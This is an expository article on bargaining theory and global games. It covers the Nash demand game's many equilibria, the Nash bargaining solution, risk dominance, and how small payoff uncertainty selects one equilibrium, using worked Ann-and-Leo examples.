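# Global games and noisy demands: how small uncertainty selects among bargaining equilibria

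## The Nash demand game and why it has many equilibria

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how two parties who can gain by cooperating agree to divide the gain. The mathematician John Nash founded the modern theory in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which gives wage talks between an employer and a union, and trade between two states, as examples. For years economists held that the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left it to psychological properties outside their model, as *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recalls. Nash thought that a theory should name one outcome, and *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) offered two ways to find it. One starts from general properties that a reasonable solution should have. The other turns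 the negotiation into a game and looks for its equilibria. The game Nash used for this, in a 1953 article of the same title, is now called the Nash demand game.

### The game and its equilibria

Two players, Ann and Leo, can divide a surplus worth 1. Each writes down a claim between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. If the claims add up to 1 or less, each player gets their claim. If they add up to more, each gets the disagreement payoff, which is what a player has without an agreement. For now it is 0 for both. Neither player can revise a claim, so the game describes parties who can commit to take-it-or-leave-it demands.

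A pair of claims is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own claim, and a strict equilibrium if any such change would make that player worse off. Suppose that Ann claims 0.7 and Leo claims 0.3. If Ann lowers her claim to 0.69, she gets 0.69 and 0.01 of the surplus goes to nobody. If she raises it to 0.71, the claims add up to 1.01, more than the whole surplus, and she gets nothing. More generally, when Leo claims 1 − x, Ann gets c if she claims c ≤ x and nothing if she claims more, so her only best claim is x. The same reasoning applies to Leo, so every pair (x, 1 − x) with x strictly between 0 and 1 is a strict equilibrium.

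When the claims don't add up to 1, the only equilibrium is the one in which both players claim everything. If the claims add up to less than 1, either player can ask for more. If they add up to more than 1 and one player has claimed less than everything, the other can drop to what is left and get something instead of nothing. If both claim 1, each gets 0 and neither can do better, because the opponent has left nothing. This equilibrium isn't strict. Neither are the two extreme divisions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the player who claims 0 would also get 0 from any other claim. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) gives the same list of equilibria but mistakenly counts the extremes as strict, which doesn't affect anything below.

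Allowing players to randomise adds still more equilibria. Connell and Rasmusen work out a family of them in *Splitting a Pie*. In their simplest case, adapted to the rules above, Ann and Leo each claim 0.3 with probability 3/7 and 0.7 with probability 4/7. The low claim always yields 0.3. The high claim yields 0.7 only if the opponent claims 0.3, for an average of 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, so each player is indifferent between the two. Both claim 0.7 about a third of the time, causing talks to collapse, and each player expects 0.3 out of a surplus of 1.

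The rule that unclaimed surplus is wasted looks arbitrary. If the claims are 0.2 and 0.3, half the surplus is lost, which Connell and Rasmusen call a strange outcome for successful bargaining. They discuss two other rules for the leftover. Splitting it equally gives the players 0.45 and 0.55, and splitting it in proportion to their claims gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Neither rule eliminates any equilibrium division, because a player who claims too little still loses part of the difference to the opponent.

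### What a mismatch costs

Having many equilibria is a problem because the players may not play the same one. In one equilibrium Ann gets 0.7 and Leo gets 0.3, and in another Ann gets 0.4 and Leo gets 0.6. If Ann plays the first and claims 0.7 while Leo plays the second and claims 0.6, the claims add up to 1.3 and both get nothing. Each cell below gives Ann's payoff and then Leo's.

| | Leo claims 0.3 | Leo claims 0.6 |
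|---|---|---|
| Ann claims 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann claims 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 |

Ann and Leo can end up in the top right corner even if both reason well. Claiming 0.7 is Ann's better choice if she thinks the chance that Leo claims 0.3 is above 4/7, and claiming 0.6 is Leo's better choice if he thinks the chance that Ann claims 0.4 is above 1/2. If each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will make the lower claim, Ann claims 0.7, Leo claims 0.6, and both get nothing.

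More careful thought does not help Ann and Leo, because any claim above 0 is the best reply to some claim by the opponent. Ann therefore cannot rule out any of Leo's positive claims as irrational. Two people dividing a dollar might well both claim half, but the equal split stands out only because the example is so simple. If Ann has a better alternative than Leo, or if they are dividing tasks and territory rather than money, it is no longer obvious what should be equal. *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) quotes a passage in which Nash wrote of a "troublesome non–uniqueness", and *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) calls this non-uniqueness the game's "major downside".

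### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's other approach does give a single division. It measures outcomes in utility, a numerical scale on which a player prefers the gamble with the higher average. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If Ann and Leo both value money in proportion to its amount and would get 0 without a deal, Ann's share x maximises x(1 − x), and each gets 1/2. If Ann would instead get 0.2 without a deal, x maximises (x − 0.2)(1 − x). She then gets 0.6 and Leo gets 0.4, so each gains 0.4 over their disagreement payoff.

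The Nash solution gives both people equal gains when they can trade with money, but not in general. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter household objects. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill had kept the ball, the gains would have been 14 and 4, and the product only 56.

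Nash derived the rule of maximizing the product of the players' gains from four requirements: no other feasible agreement should be better for both players; players in identical positions should get the same; changing the units of a player's utility should not affect the outcome; and removing agreements the players would not have chosen should not change the one they choose. Suppose the units are chosen so that the feasible agreement with the largest product gives each player a gain of 1. No other feasible agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the feasible agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose best points lie on the line where the gains add up to 2. In that larger set, the first two requirements imply that the players choose (1, 1). By the fourth requirement, they still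 choose (1, 1) when the infeasible agreements are removed.

The players' utilities reflect their attitudes to risk. Suppose Leo's utility is proportional to the money he receives, while Ann's utility from a share x is √x. Ann is risk averse, since she values a sure 0.25 as much as an even chance of getting the whole surplus. The solution now maximises √x(1 − x), which gives Ann 1/3 and Leo 2/3. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, call the general result, that risk aversion reduces a player's share, one of the most frequently quoted in the field. They also note that the agreed division involves no gamble, so it is unclear why Ann's dislike of gambles should matter. One answer, which they trace to the economist Alvin Roth, is that she fears the talks will fail. But Nash's model contains no probability of failure, and Volij and Winter doubt that a probability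 from outside the model can explain the result. A model with noisy claims includes that probability.

The result has limits. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that when agreements are gambles that may leave a player worse off than no deal, the more risk-averse player can do better, because the opponent has to compensate that player for the risk. Risk aversion also leaves the demand game's equilibria unchanged. If Ann's payoff is √x instead of x, every division that was an equilibrium before is still one.

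The asymmetric Nash solution, which Anbarci and Sun trace to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972 and Ehud Kalai in 1977, maximises the same product with unequal exponents: (x₁ − d₁)^α (x₂ − d₂)^(1−α). Here x₁ and x₂ are the players' payoffs, d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs, and α, between 0 and 1, is the first player's bargaining weight. With proportional utility, no fallback and α = 0.7, Ann gets 0.7. If she can fall back on 0.2, she gets that plus 70 per cent of the remaining 0.8, or 0.76 in total.

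If Ann values money in proportion to its amount and has a weight of 1/3, the formula gives the same division as the square-root utility above, so an observer who sees her accept a third cannot tell whether her position is weak or she dislikes risk. Also, every division (x, 1 − x) short of the extremes is the asymmetric solution for the weight α = x. Predicting "an asymmetric Nash solution" therefore rules out almost no division unless something outside the formula fixes the weights. Binmore and colleagues derive them from the players' impatience. If the weights come from noise instead, the noise has to be something one could know in advance.

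### Where uncertainty enters

In the demand game as described, players are uncertain only about the opponent's choice, and the equilibria leave out even that uncertainty. Theorists have added small amounts of uncertainty in three places.

The players may be unsure of the payoffs. For example, an employer and a union may each have a slightly wrong estimate of next year's profit, and neither sees the other's estimate. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme modeled this kind of uncertainty in their 1993 work on global games, in which payoffs depend on a random state that each player observes with a small private error.

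The claims themselves may be misreported. In *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors* (Van Essen, 2014), a buyer and a seller send their prices through an intermediary who misreports each by a random amount, much as the software behind an online market may round prices in ways its users do not know. If Ann and Leo each claim 0.5, their claims fit exactly, so independent errors that are as likely to raise a claim as to lower it make the claims clash half the time, however small the errors are. Each player therefore has to weigh a larger claim against a lower agreement probability, the chance that the two intended claims turn out to be compatible. Nash's 1953 remedy, later called smoothing, also replaced the sharp line between compatible and incompatible claims with a probability.

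Even when the surplus is known and every claim arrives without error, Ann may be slightly unsure what Leo will ask for. Andersson and colleagues model this strategic uncertainty by giving each player a probability distribution over the opponent's claim and then shrinking its spread. The same three economists return to the demand game in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty in the Nash Demand Game* (2018). They do not explain where the beliefs come from, which makes the model easy to apply, but its predictions can be no better than the beliefs the modeller puts in.

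### Common knowledge

Payoff uncertainty differs from the other two because, when each player has seen something the other has not, Ann has to ask what Leo saw, what Leo thinks she saw, and so on. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement made to both players in the same room comes close to making a fact common knowledge, unlike two private letters with the same text. Nash assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge" of the other's preferences, and analysts of the demand game usually assume its rules and payoffs are common knowledge.

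A small departure from this can matter a great deal, as an example based on Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows. Suppose Ann and Leo can choose only between the claims in the table. If they fail to agree, Leo usually gets nothing, but with probability 1/10 he has an offer of 0.5 from a third party. If he has the offer, he does better to claim 0.6 whatever Ann does, because he gets either 0.6 or 0.5, while the low claim gives him 0.3. If he has no offer, his computer sends Ann's a message saying so. Her computer confirms receipt, his confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost, which happens to each one with probability 1/100. Each player sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

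If Ann has received nothing, Leo probably has the offer (the probability is about 0.92), so she expects him to claim 0.6 and claims 0.4. Now suppose that Leo has no offer, and that his computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either his message or her confirmation failed, and the probability that it was his message is 0.5025. In that case Ann claims 0.4, so claiming 0.6 earns him at least 0.6 × 0.5025 ≈ 0.3015 on average. This is more than a sure 0.3, so he claims 0.6. If Ann's computer has sent one confirmation and received nothing more, the probability is again 0.5025 that the confirmation failed and Leo will claim 0.6. Her high claim would earn her at most 0.35 on average and her low claim earns 0.4, so she claims 0.4. The same argument applies after every further message. Even after fifty messages, when each player knows that Leo has no offer, knows that the other knows it,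 and so on through dozens of levels, 40/60 is the only outcome left. If the absence of an offer were common knowledge, 70/30 would be an equilibrium as well.

The example is somewhat rigged, because Ann and Leo have only two claims each instead of a continuum, and the rare event pushes towards 60 for Leo. If it had pushed towards 70 for Ann, the chain would have broken, because 40/60 is the risk-dominant equilibrium of the two, the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. It is still open whether a single equilibrium survives as the uncertainty shrinks to zero when players can choose from the full range of claims. It is also open whether the same equilibrium survives when the uncertainty comes from doubts about payoffs, errors in the claims or hazy beliefs instead of failing messages.

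## How small uncertainty about payoffs can leave one equilibrium

In the email example, Ann and Leo lost common knowledge through an unusual setup in which their computers kept confirming each other's confirmations. Two people who estimate the same quantity with small errors lack common knowledge of it in much the same way. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, built a general model on this idea and showed that tiny errors of this kind can leave a single equilibrium in games with two players and two actions each.

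In a global game, payoffs depend on a number θ, called the state, that chance determines before anyone moves. Each player sees only a private signal, equal to θ plus a small random error, and then chooses an action. The players know how likely the states and errors are, so Ann can infer something from her signal about θ, about Leo's signal, and about what Leo believes hers to be. The possible states must also include dominance regions, where one action is best for a player whatever the other does. These states can be rare and far from the actual one.

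### The investment game

*Global Games*, a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), works through Carlsson and van Damme's own example in detail. Two players each decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays θ if the other player invests too and θ − 1 if not. Staying out pays 0. Ann's payoff again comes first in each cell.

| | Leo invests | Leo stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann invests | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
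| Ann stays out | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players know θ, both invest when θ is above 1, because investing is profitable even for a player who invests alone. Neither invests when θ is below 0, because investing loses money even if both do it. Between 0 and 1 there are two strict equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which both stay out. At θ = 0.3, for instance, each player gets 0.3 if both invest, but a player who invests alone loses 0.7.

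Now suppose that each player sees only a noisy signal of θ. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so about two thirds of signals fall within 0.1 of the truth. Before the players see their signals, all values of θ from well below 0 to well above 1 are equally likely. Ann's best estimate of θ is then her signal, x. Leo's signal differs from hers because both contain errors, so she expects it to lie around x with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. Investing gives her θ, less 1 if Leo stays out, so her expected payoff from investing is x minus the probability that Leo stays out. She should invest when this is positive.

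Ann doesn't know Leo's strategy, but she can rule some strategies out. Leo will invest if his signal is above 1 and stay out if it is below 0, whatever he expects her to do. Suppose her signal is 0.9. The worst case for her if she invests is that Leo invests only when his signal is above 1. Given her signal, his is below 1 with probability 0.76, so even in this case her expected payoff from investing is 0.9 − 0.76 = 0.14, and she should invest. The worst-case payoff falls to zero at a signal of about 0.852. Ann therefore invests above that point, and so does Leo, who can reason in the same way.

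In the worst case, Leo is now certain to invest at any signal above 0.852, not just above 1. Ann repeats the calculation with this new boundary and finds that she should invest at any signal above 0.755. The same reasoning also works upwards from low signals. If Ann sees 0.1, the best case for investing is that Leo invests at every signal above 0. There is still a 0.24 probability that his signal is below 0 and he stays out, so her expected payoff from investing is 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14, and she stays out. The table shows how the two boundaries move towards each other.

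| Further rounds of elimination | Both stay out below | Both invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 13 | 0.491 | 0.509 |

The boundaries meet at 1/2, so the only strategy that survives is to invest when the signal is above 1/2 and stay out when it is below. At a signal of exactly 1/2, a player may do either.

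They meet at 1/2 because a player at the cutoff thinks the other player is equally likely to invest or not. Suppose that both players invest above some signal k and that Ann's signal is exactly k. Leo invests if his signal is higher than hers. Since all states were equally likely beforehand, she can't infer from her signal whether her error is larger or smaller than his, so the chance that his signal is higher is 1/2. Her expected payoff from investing is k − 1/2, and she is indifferent only if k = 1/2. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so the cutoff is the same for a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.0001.

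Smaller errors make the players better at coordinating. When θ is 0.6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, each player invests with probability 0.84, and about 27 per cent of the time one of them invests alone. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a player almost never invests alone. The players then behave almost as if they both knew θ and had agreed to invest whenever it exceeds 1/2.

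### How distant states matter

It is strange that states below 0 or above 1 should matter when the errors are so small. If both players see 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.01, both are almost certain that θ lies between 0.27 and 0.33. They are also almost certain that they would each gain about 0.3 by investing together, yet neither invests.

The reason lies in what they believe about each other. Ann is more than 90 per cent sure that θ is above 0, and more than 90 per cent sure that Leo is equally sure. But at every further level she has to allow for the chance that Leo's signal is a little lower than hers, and that he makes the same allowance for her. By Morris and Shin's formula, this chain of beliefs holds for 16 levels at a signal of 0.3 and breaks at the 17th. They show that for any degree of confidence above one half, the chain breaks at some level, whatever the signals. The players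 never come close to common knowledge that investing together would pay, even though each of them knows it. A player with a signal of 0.3 therefore has to consider what people would do at signals far from 0.3. Carlsson and van Damme call this taking a "global perspective".

The result is inefficient, because both players would gain from investing together whenever θ is above 0, but they stay out when θ is between 0 and 1/2. But their reluctance is not absurd. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme describe a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. This is the investment game at θ = 0.1, in units of $100,000. They think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

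Letting the players announce their signals before they choose helps in some versions of the game. Morris and Shin report an analysis by Baliga and Morris of such announcements when each player's payoff also changes slightly whenever the other invests. If the change is a small loss, there is an equilibrium in which both players tell the truth and invest whenever that is efficient. If it is a small gain, that equilibrium disappears, because Ann wants Leo to invest even when she plans to stay out, which gives her a reason to exaggerate.

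### Risk dominance

The investment game treats the two players alike, so the answer of 1/2 is easy to reach. To tell which equilibrium the errors select in an asymmetric game, we need a way to compare equilibria when the players have different amounts at stake. Risk dominance, which Harsanyi and Selten proposed in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection, compares equilibria by the product of the players' losses from deviating.

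Suppose Ann gets 3 and Leo gets 1 if both invest, either loses 2 by investing alone, and either gets 0 by staying out.

| | Leo invests | Leo stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann invests | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Ann stays out | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both invest, Ann would lose 3 by pulling out and Leo would lose 1, so the product of their losses is 3. If both stay out, each would lose 2 by investing alone, so the product is 4. Staying out is risk dominant because its product is larger, although both would be better off if both invested.

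The products measure how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand. Ann breaks even on investing if she gives probability 2/5 to Leo investing, since 3 × 2/5 = 2 × 3/5. Leo has less to gain, so he breaks even only if he gives probability 2/3 to Ann investing. Oyama (2024) shows in the lecture notes *Global Games* that, in any two-player game with two actions each and two strict equilibria, an equilibrium is risk dominant exactly when its two thresholds add up to less than 1. Here the thresholds for investing add up to 16/15, slightly more than 1, so investing is not risk dominant.

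The idea of risk dominance draws on bargaining theory. Carlsson and van Damme recall in the stag hunt paper that Nash, in 1953, considered a game in which the players get a division only if both propose it. A player who deviates from an agreed division loses the whole gain over the disagreement payoff, so the equilibrium with the largest product of the players' losses is the Nash bargaining solution. Harsanyi and Selten wanted a definition of risk dominance that would reproduce this result. In the demand game, however, a player who claims slightly too little loses only the difference, so the equilibrium with the largest product of losses is not automatically the Nash solution.

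### The theorem

Elimination worked in the investment game because investing becomes more attractive when the other player invests. A game has strategic complementarities if, under some ordering of the actions, each player gains more from raising their action when the other player's action is higher. The demand game with two claims each has this property if we reverse the order of Leo's claims. The reversal is needed because a higher claim by Leo makes a lower claim better for Ann. Every game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria has complementarities under some ordering, so Carlsson and van Damme did not have to assume them separately.

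Yildiz states their theorem compactly in *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes. In a game with two players and two actions each, suppose that a continuous path of states leads from a starting state to one where an equilibrium's actions are strictly dominant. Suppose also that this equilibrium is risk dominant, or the only equilibrium, at every state along the path. Then, once the errors are small enough, its actions are the only ones that survive elimination at the starting state.

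The lopsided game has such a path. Let the state t be an amount added to each player's payoff from investing, whether or not the other invests, so that the table above describes t = 0. As t falls, the product of losses for investing shrinks and the product for staying out grows. Once t is below −3, staying out is dominant for both players. An unbroken path therefore runs from t = 0 to the lower dominance region, and players whose signals are close to 0 stay out. The two products are equal at t = 1/8. Investing is risk dominant above that point and dominant above t = 2. With very small errors, the players therefore invest above 1/8 and stay out below it.

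Each dominance region forces players only toward the action that is dominant there. If the state in the original investment game could never fall below 0.05, elimination would still force the players to invest when the state is above 1/2, because the upper dominance region would remain. But nothing would force them to stay out when the state is below 1/2, so always investing would also be an equilibrium. Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018), in *Monotone Global Games*, use this to extend the theorem. Their version needs only one dominance region, in which the action must be dominant for all players but one. In the lopsided game, staying out is dominant for Leo when t is below −1, which is enough to start the elimination.

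The theorem also needs some conditions on the uncertainty. The prior, meaning the probabilities that the players give to the states before they see their signals, must have a smooth and bounded density that is positive everywhere in the range of states. A prior that excluded the dominance regions would leave elimination with nowhere to start, although it doesn't matter how unlikely those regions are. The errors must be bounded, independent of the state, and have a continuous density. They need not be symmetric, and Ann's errors may be larger than Leo's or correlated with them. (The bell curve has no bounds and so falls outside this version, but the calculation above deals with it directly.)

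The shape of the prior stops mattering as the errors shrink because any smooth prior is nearly flat over the small range of states that a signal leaves possible. Suppose a state near 1 is twice as likely as a state near 0, with the density rising steadily in between. If Ann's signal confines θ to an interval 0.002 wide, the density changes by at most 0.2 per cent across it, so she loses almost nothing by treating the states in it as equally likely. This requires the prior to stay fixed while the signals improve. If the prior becomes more precise along with the signals at a suitable rate, the cutoff in the investment game can end up anywhere between 0 and 1, as the 2024 version of Yildiz's notes shows.

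### Why the shape of the errors does not matter

Oyama's notes give a short proof based on the errors in the signals. Let Ann's cutoff be a and Leo's be b. When Ann's signal is exactly a, she expects Leo to invest if his signal exceeds hers by at least b − a. When Leo's signal is exactly b, he expects Ann to invest if his signal exceeds hers by at most b − a. With a flat prior, the gap between the signals is the gap between the errors, and its distribution is the same whatever signal either player sees. The two events are complementary, so their probabilities add up to 1.

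If Leo's errors tend to be high, for example, Ann at her cutoff may be 70 per cent sure that he will invest, and Leo at his cutoff is then only 30 per cent sure that she will. The errors can change how sure each player is, but the two probabilities still add up to 100 per cent.

At the cutoff, each player is indifferent, so the player's belief must equal the threshold probability at which investing breaks even. Since the two beliefs add up to 1, the two thresholds must too, which is the condition under which neither equilibrium risk dominates the other. In the lopsided game it holds at t = 1/8, where Ann's threshold is 3/8 and Leo's is 5/8. With any positive size of error, their cutoffs differ a little. If the errors are independent bell curves of equal size, Ann's cutoff is lower than Leo's by a little less than half a standard deviation, which is why she is less than 50 per cent sure at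 her cutoff that he will invest. As the errors shrink, both cutoffs converge on 1/8.

Morris and Shin point out that the theorem combines two results. Limit uniqueness means that only one strategy profile survives as the noise shrinks to zero, and noise-independent selection means that the same profile survives for every distribution of the noise. Larger games can have limit uniqueness without noise-independent selection. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved limit uniqueness for any number of players and actions, but found that the surviving profile may depend on fine details of the noise.

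Even when the form of the noise does not affect which equilibrium is selected, that equilibrium need not be risk dominant if there are more than two players. In Carlsson and van Damme's stag hunt paper, hunters can either hunt a stag together, which succeeds only if all of them take part, or catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth 1, three hunters in a global game give up the stag when a hare is worth more than 1/3. Under Harsanyi and Selten's definition, giving up the stag becomes risk dominant only when a hare is worth more than about 0.38. With two hunters, both thresholds are 1/2.

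The same paper shows that uncertainty about payoffs is not always enough to leave one equilibrium. Take two hunters and a hare worth 0.8. If they observe the value of the hare with small errors, they both go after hares, because 0.8 is above 1/2. Suppose instead that they both know the ordinary value is 0.8, but each has a separate 1 per cent chance of coming across a hare worth more than the stag. If each hunts the stag unless they find such a hare, a hunter who hasn't found one expects 0.99 from hunting the stag, which is more than 0.8. Hunting the stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is chasing hares. Each hunter's luck is independent of the other's, so doubt cannot spread between them as it does between Ann and Leo, whose signals rise and fall together.

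Carlsson and van Damme think the choice between the two models depends on the situation. An employer and a union who estimate the same year's profit will tend to have correlated signals. If each privately knows of an unrelated outside offer, their information may well be independent.

### Whether players have to reason that far

The elimination argument requires Ann to reason through many rounds, and the smaller the uncertainty, the more rounds she needs. When the standard deviation is 0.1, it takes 13 rounds beyond the obvious one to bring the boundaries within 0.01 of 1/2. When it is 0.01, it takes more than 100, because each round moves a boundary by only about the size of an error. Each player must also trust the other to follow the argument, and few people would trust a stranger to follow it through a hundred rounds.

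Morris and Shin answer that players can choose the right action without any of this. Ann can estimate θ from her signal, assume that Leo is equally likely to invest or stay out, and take the better action. If she sees 0.7, she expects a payoff of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 from investing, so she invests. Her belief about Leo is wrong, since he invests with probability 0.92 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but this method gives her the equilibrium action at every signal. Morris and Shin concede that the reasoning "sounds very suspicious game theoretically".

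Morris and Shin offer this shortcut for games with symmetric payoffs, and it can fail in other games. In the lopsided game at t = 0, Ann would expect half of 3 minus half of 2, a gain of 0.5, and invest. Leo would expect half of 1 minus half of 2, a loss of 0.5, so he would stay out and Ann would lose 2.

A better reply is that players can learn the cutoff. In the model in *Learning in Bayesian Games with Binary Actions* (Beggs 2005), each player starts with some cutoff and plays the game repeatedly, with a new state and new signals each time. After each round, players learn what their payoff would have been from investing and from staying out. A player lowers the cutoff a little if investing would have been better and raises it if staying out would have been better. Signals close to the current cutoff count for more than distant ones, and the adjustments shrink over time. Players need not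 know how the errors are distributed, and they never see each other's signals or cutoffs. Beggs doubts an older argument for learning because it assumed that players could see each other's cutoffs.

In the version that Beggs published in 2009, the players' strategies converge with probability 1 to the game's equilibrium if it is unique. Players no longer need a hundred rounds of reasoning, but they do need a long history of similar games, so the result is of little help to two parties who meet once. It also fits what Beggs reports from experiments, where people tend to use cutoffs but do not use the predicted one right away.

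Learning can produce a cutoff even when nobody makes any errors. In *Contagion through learning*, Steiner and Stewart (2008) let two players see θ exactly, but θ changes every time, so they never play the same game twice. Each player judges the current game by the average payoffs in past games, giving more weight to more similar ones. Players soon learn to invest when θ is above 1. In a game just below 1, the other player invested in some of the similar past games, so investing looks good there too, and it spreads to lower values of θ. Staying out spreads upwards from 0 in the same way. If players give equal weight to past games on either side of the current one, and only close neighbours count, the cutoff is 1/2.

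This process involves no reasoning about beliefs, but it loses the most attractive part of the theorem because the form of the blur affects the outcome. Suppose that both players give 70 per cent of the weight to past games with a higher θ than the current one. At the cutoff, each then acts as if the other will invest with probability 0.7, and the cutoff falls to about 0.3. Two players who know the errors and share a prior could not both be so confident, because their probabilities have to add up to 1. Steiner and Stewart's learners can be, because each in effect treats his or her own view of the state as blurred and the other's as perfect.

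The speed of learning can also matter. In *Inertial Coordination Games* (2024), players receive private information over time about a lasting condition, while the state also depends on past play. The risk-dominant action prevails in the long run if and only if the precision of players' beliefs grows more slowly than the square of elapsed time. If players receive one equally informative signal per period, precision grows in proportion to time, which is slow enough.

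## Payoff uncertainty in a bargaining game with two or more possible claims

A negotiation with only two possible divisions gives each player two actions, as the investment game does. Suppose a mediator has drafted two settlements for Ann and Leo, one with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. Each then makes either a high claim or a low one. Carlsson and van Damme's theorem for games with two actions per player covers this case if one division risk dominates the other and the players' uncertainty about payoffs takes a suitable form, which is the harder condition to meet.

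### Which of two divisions is risk dominant

At the 0.7/0.3 division, Ann loses 0.3 if she alone switches to her low claim, because she gets 0.4 instead of 0.7. If Leo alone switches to his high claim, the talks break down and he loses his whole 0.3. The product of these losses is 0.09. At 0.4/0.6, Ann loses 0.4 if she alone switches to her high claim, because the talks break down, and Leo loses 0.3 if he alone switches to his low claim. The product is 0.12, so 0.4/0.6 is risk dominant. The Nash products, 0.21 for 0.7/0.3 and 0.24 for 0.4/0.6, rank the divisions in the same order and also differ by 0.03.

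The match is exact for any two divisions. Measure everything as a gain over the disagreement payoff, and let Ann's high and low claims give her A and a, and Leo's give him B and b. The two efficient divisions are then (A, b) and (a, B). At (A, b) Ann can lose A − a and Leo can lose b, so the product of the losses is Ab − ab. At (a, B) Ann can lose a and Leo can lose B − b, so the product is aB − ab. Each product of losses is the Nash product of that division less the same amount, ab, which is the product of the gains when both players claim low. The division with the larger Nash product is therefore always the risk-dominant one. (The step uses the rule that unclaimed surplus is lost, since a player who claims low would otherwise lose less than A − a or B − b.)

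If both players value money in proportion to its amount, the risk-dominant division is the one nearer to the Nash solution, because the Nash product falls equally on either side of that solution. With no fallbacks, the solution gives Ann 0.5, so 0.4/0.6 is risk dominant over 0.7/0.3. If Ann has a fallback of 0.2, the solution gives her 0.6, and 0.7/0.3 becomes risk dominant. The switch comes at a fallback of 0.1.

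Risk aversion leaves the demand game's equilibria unchanged, but it can change which of them is risk dominant. When each player's payoff is proportional to their share, an equal split is risk dominant over a division that gives Ann 1/3 and Leo 2/3. If Ann's payoff is instead √x, where x is her share, the product of the two players' payoffs is about 0.354 for the equal split and 0.385 for the other division, so the other division becomes risk dominant. A cautious Ann has reason to fear a breakdown because she cannot be sure which division Leo has in mind.

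Players in the demand game can make any claim, but Kamijo (2023), in *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game*, showed that the other claims don't affect the comparison of two divisions. Harsanyi and Selten's full definition imagines players who know that one of two equilibria will be played but not which, and who may respond with any claim. Suppose Leo thinks Ann will claim either 0.7 or 0.4. A claim of 0.3 always succeeds, so he has no reason to claim less. A claim between 0.3 and 0.6 succeeds only when 0.6 would, and a claim above 0.6 always fails. His best claim is therefore either 0.3 or 0.6, and he prefers 0.6 if he thinks Ann is more likely to claim 0.4 than 0.7.

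Under the definition, Ann then treats every belief Leo might hold as equally likely. Half of those beliefs lead him to claim 0.3, so she gives that claim a probability of 1/2. That is less than the 4/7 she would need to risk claiming 0.7, so she claims 0.4. By the same reasoning, Leo expects Ann to claim 0.4 with probability 4/7, which is more than the 1/2 he needs, so he claims 0.6.

Risk dominance can be circular, with one equilibrium beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. Kamijo's result rules this out in the demand game, because a single number ranks all the divisions, and the Nash solution beats every other division in pairwise comparisons. Harsanyi and Selten proved this earlier for the simpler game in which both players must propose the same division, and Anbarci and Feltovich extended it to the demand game in 2013 for two common families of utility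 functions. Kamijo's proof requires only that the Nash product have a unique maximum, so it also covers many risk-loving players.

Harsanyi and Selten's criterion is only a definition and doesn't explain why two people who know all the payoffs would follow it. A global game would explain this if small doubts about payoffs forced Ann and Leo to the division the criterion selects.

### Doubts about what happens without a deal

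Suppose Ann and Leo are dissolving a partnership. The two possible divisions are now 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7. If both claim 0.7, they lose the surplus and the dispute goes to court, where a judge orders Leo to pay Ann an amount θ. If θ is negative, Ann pays Leo. Each has a lawyer's estimate of θ that contains a small error.

| | Leo claims 0.3 | Leo claims 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann claims 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | θ, −θ |
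| Ann claims 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |

The Nash product of the 0.7/0.3 division is (0.7 − θ)(0.3 + θ) = 0.21 + 0.4θ − θ², and that of the 0.3/0.7 division is (0.3 − θ)(0.7 + θ) = 0.21 − 0.4θ − θ². The division Ann favours is therefore risk dominant when θ is positive, and the one Leo favours is risk dominant when θ is negative.

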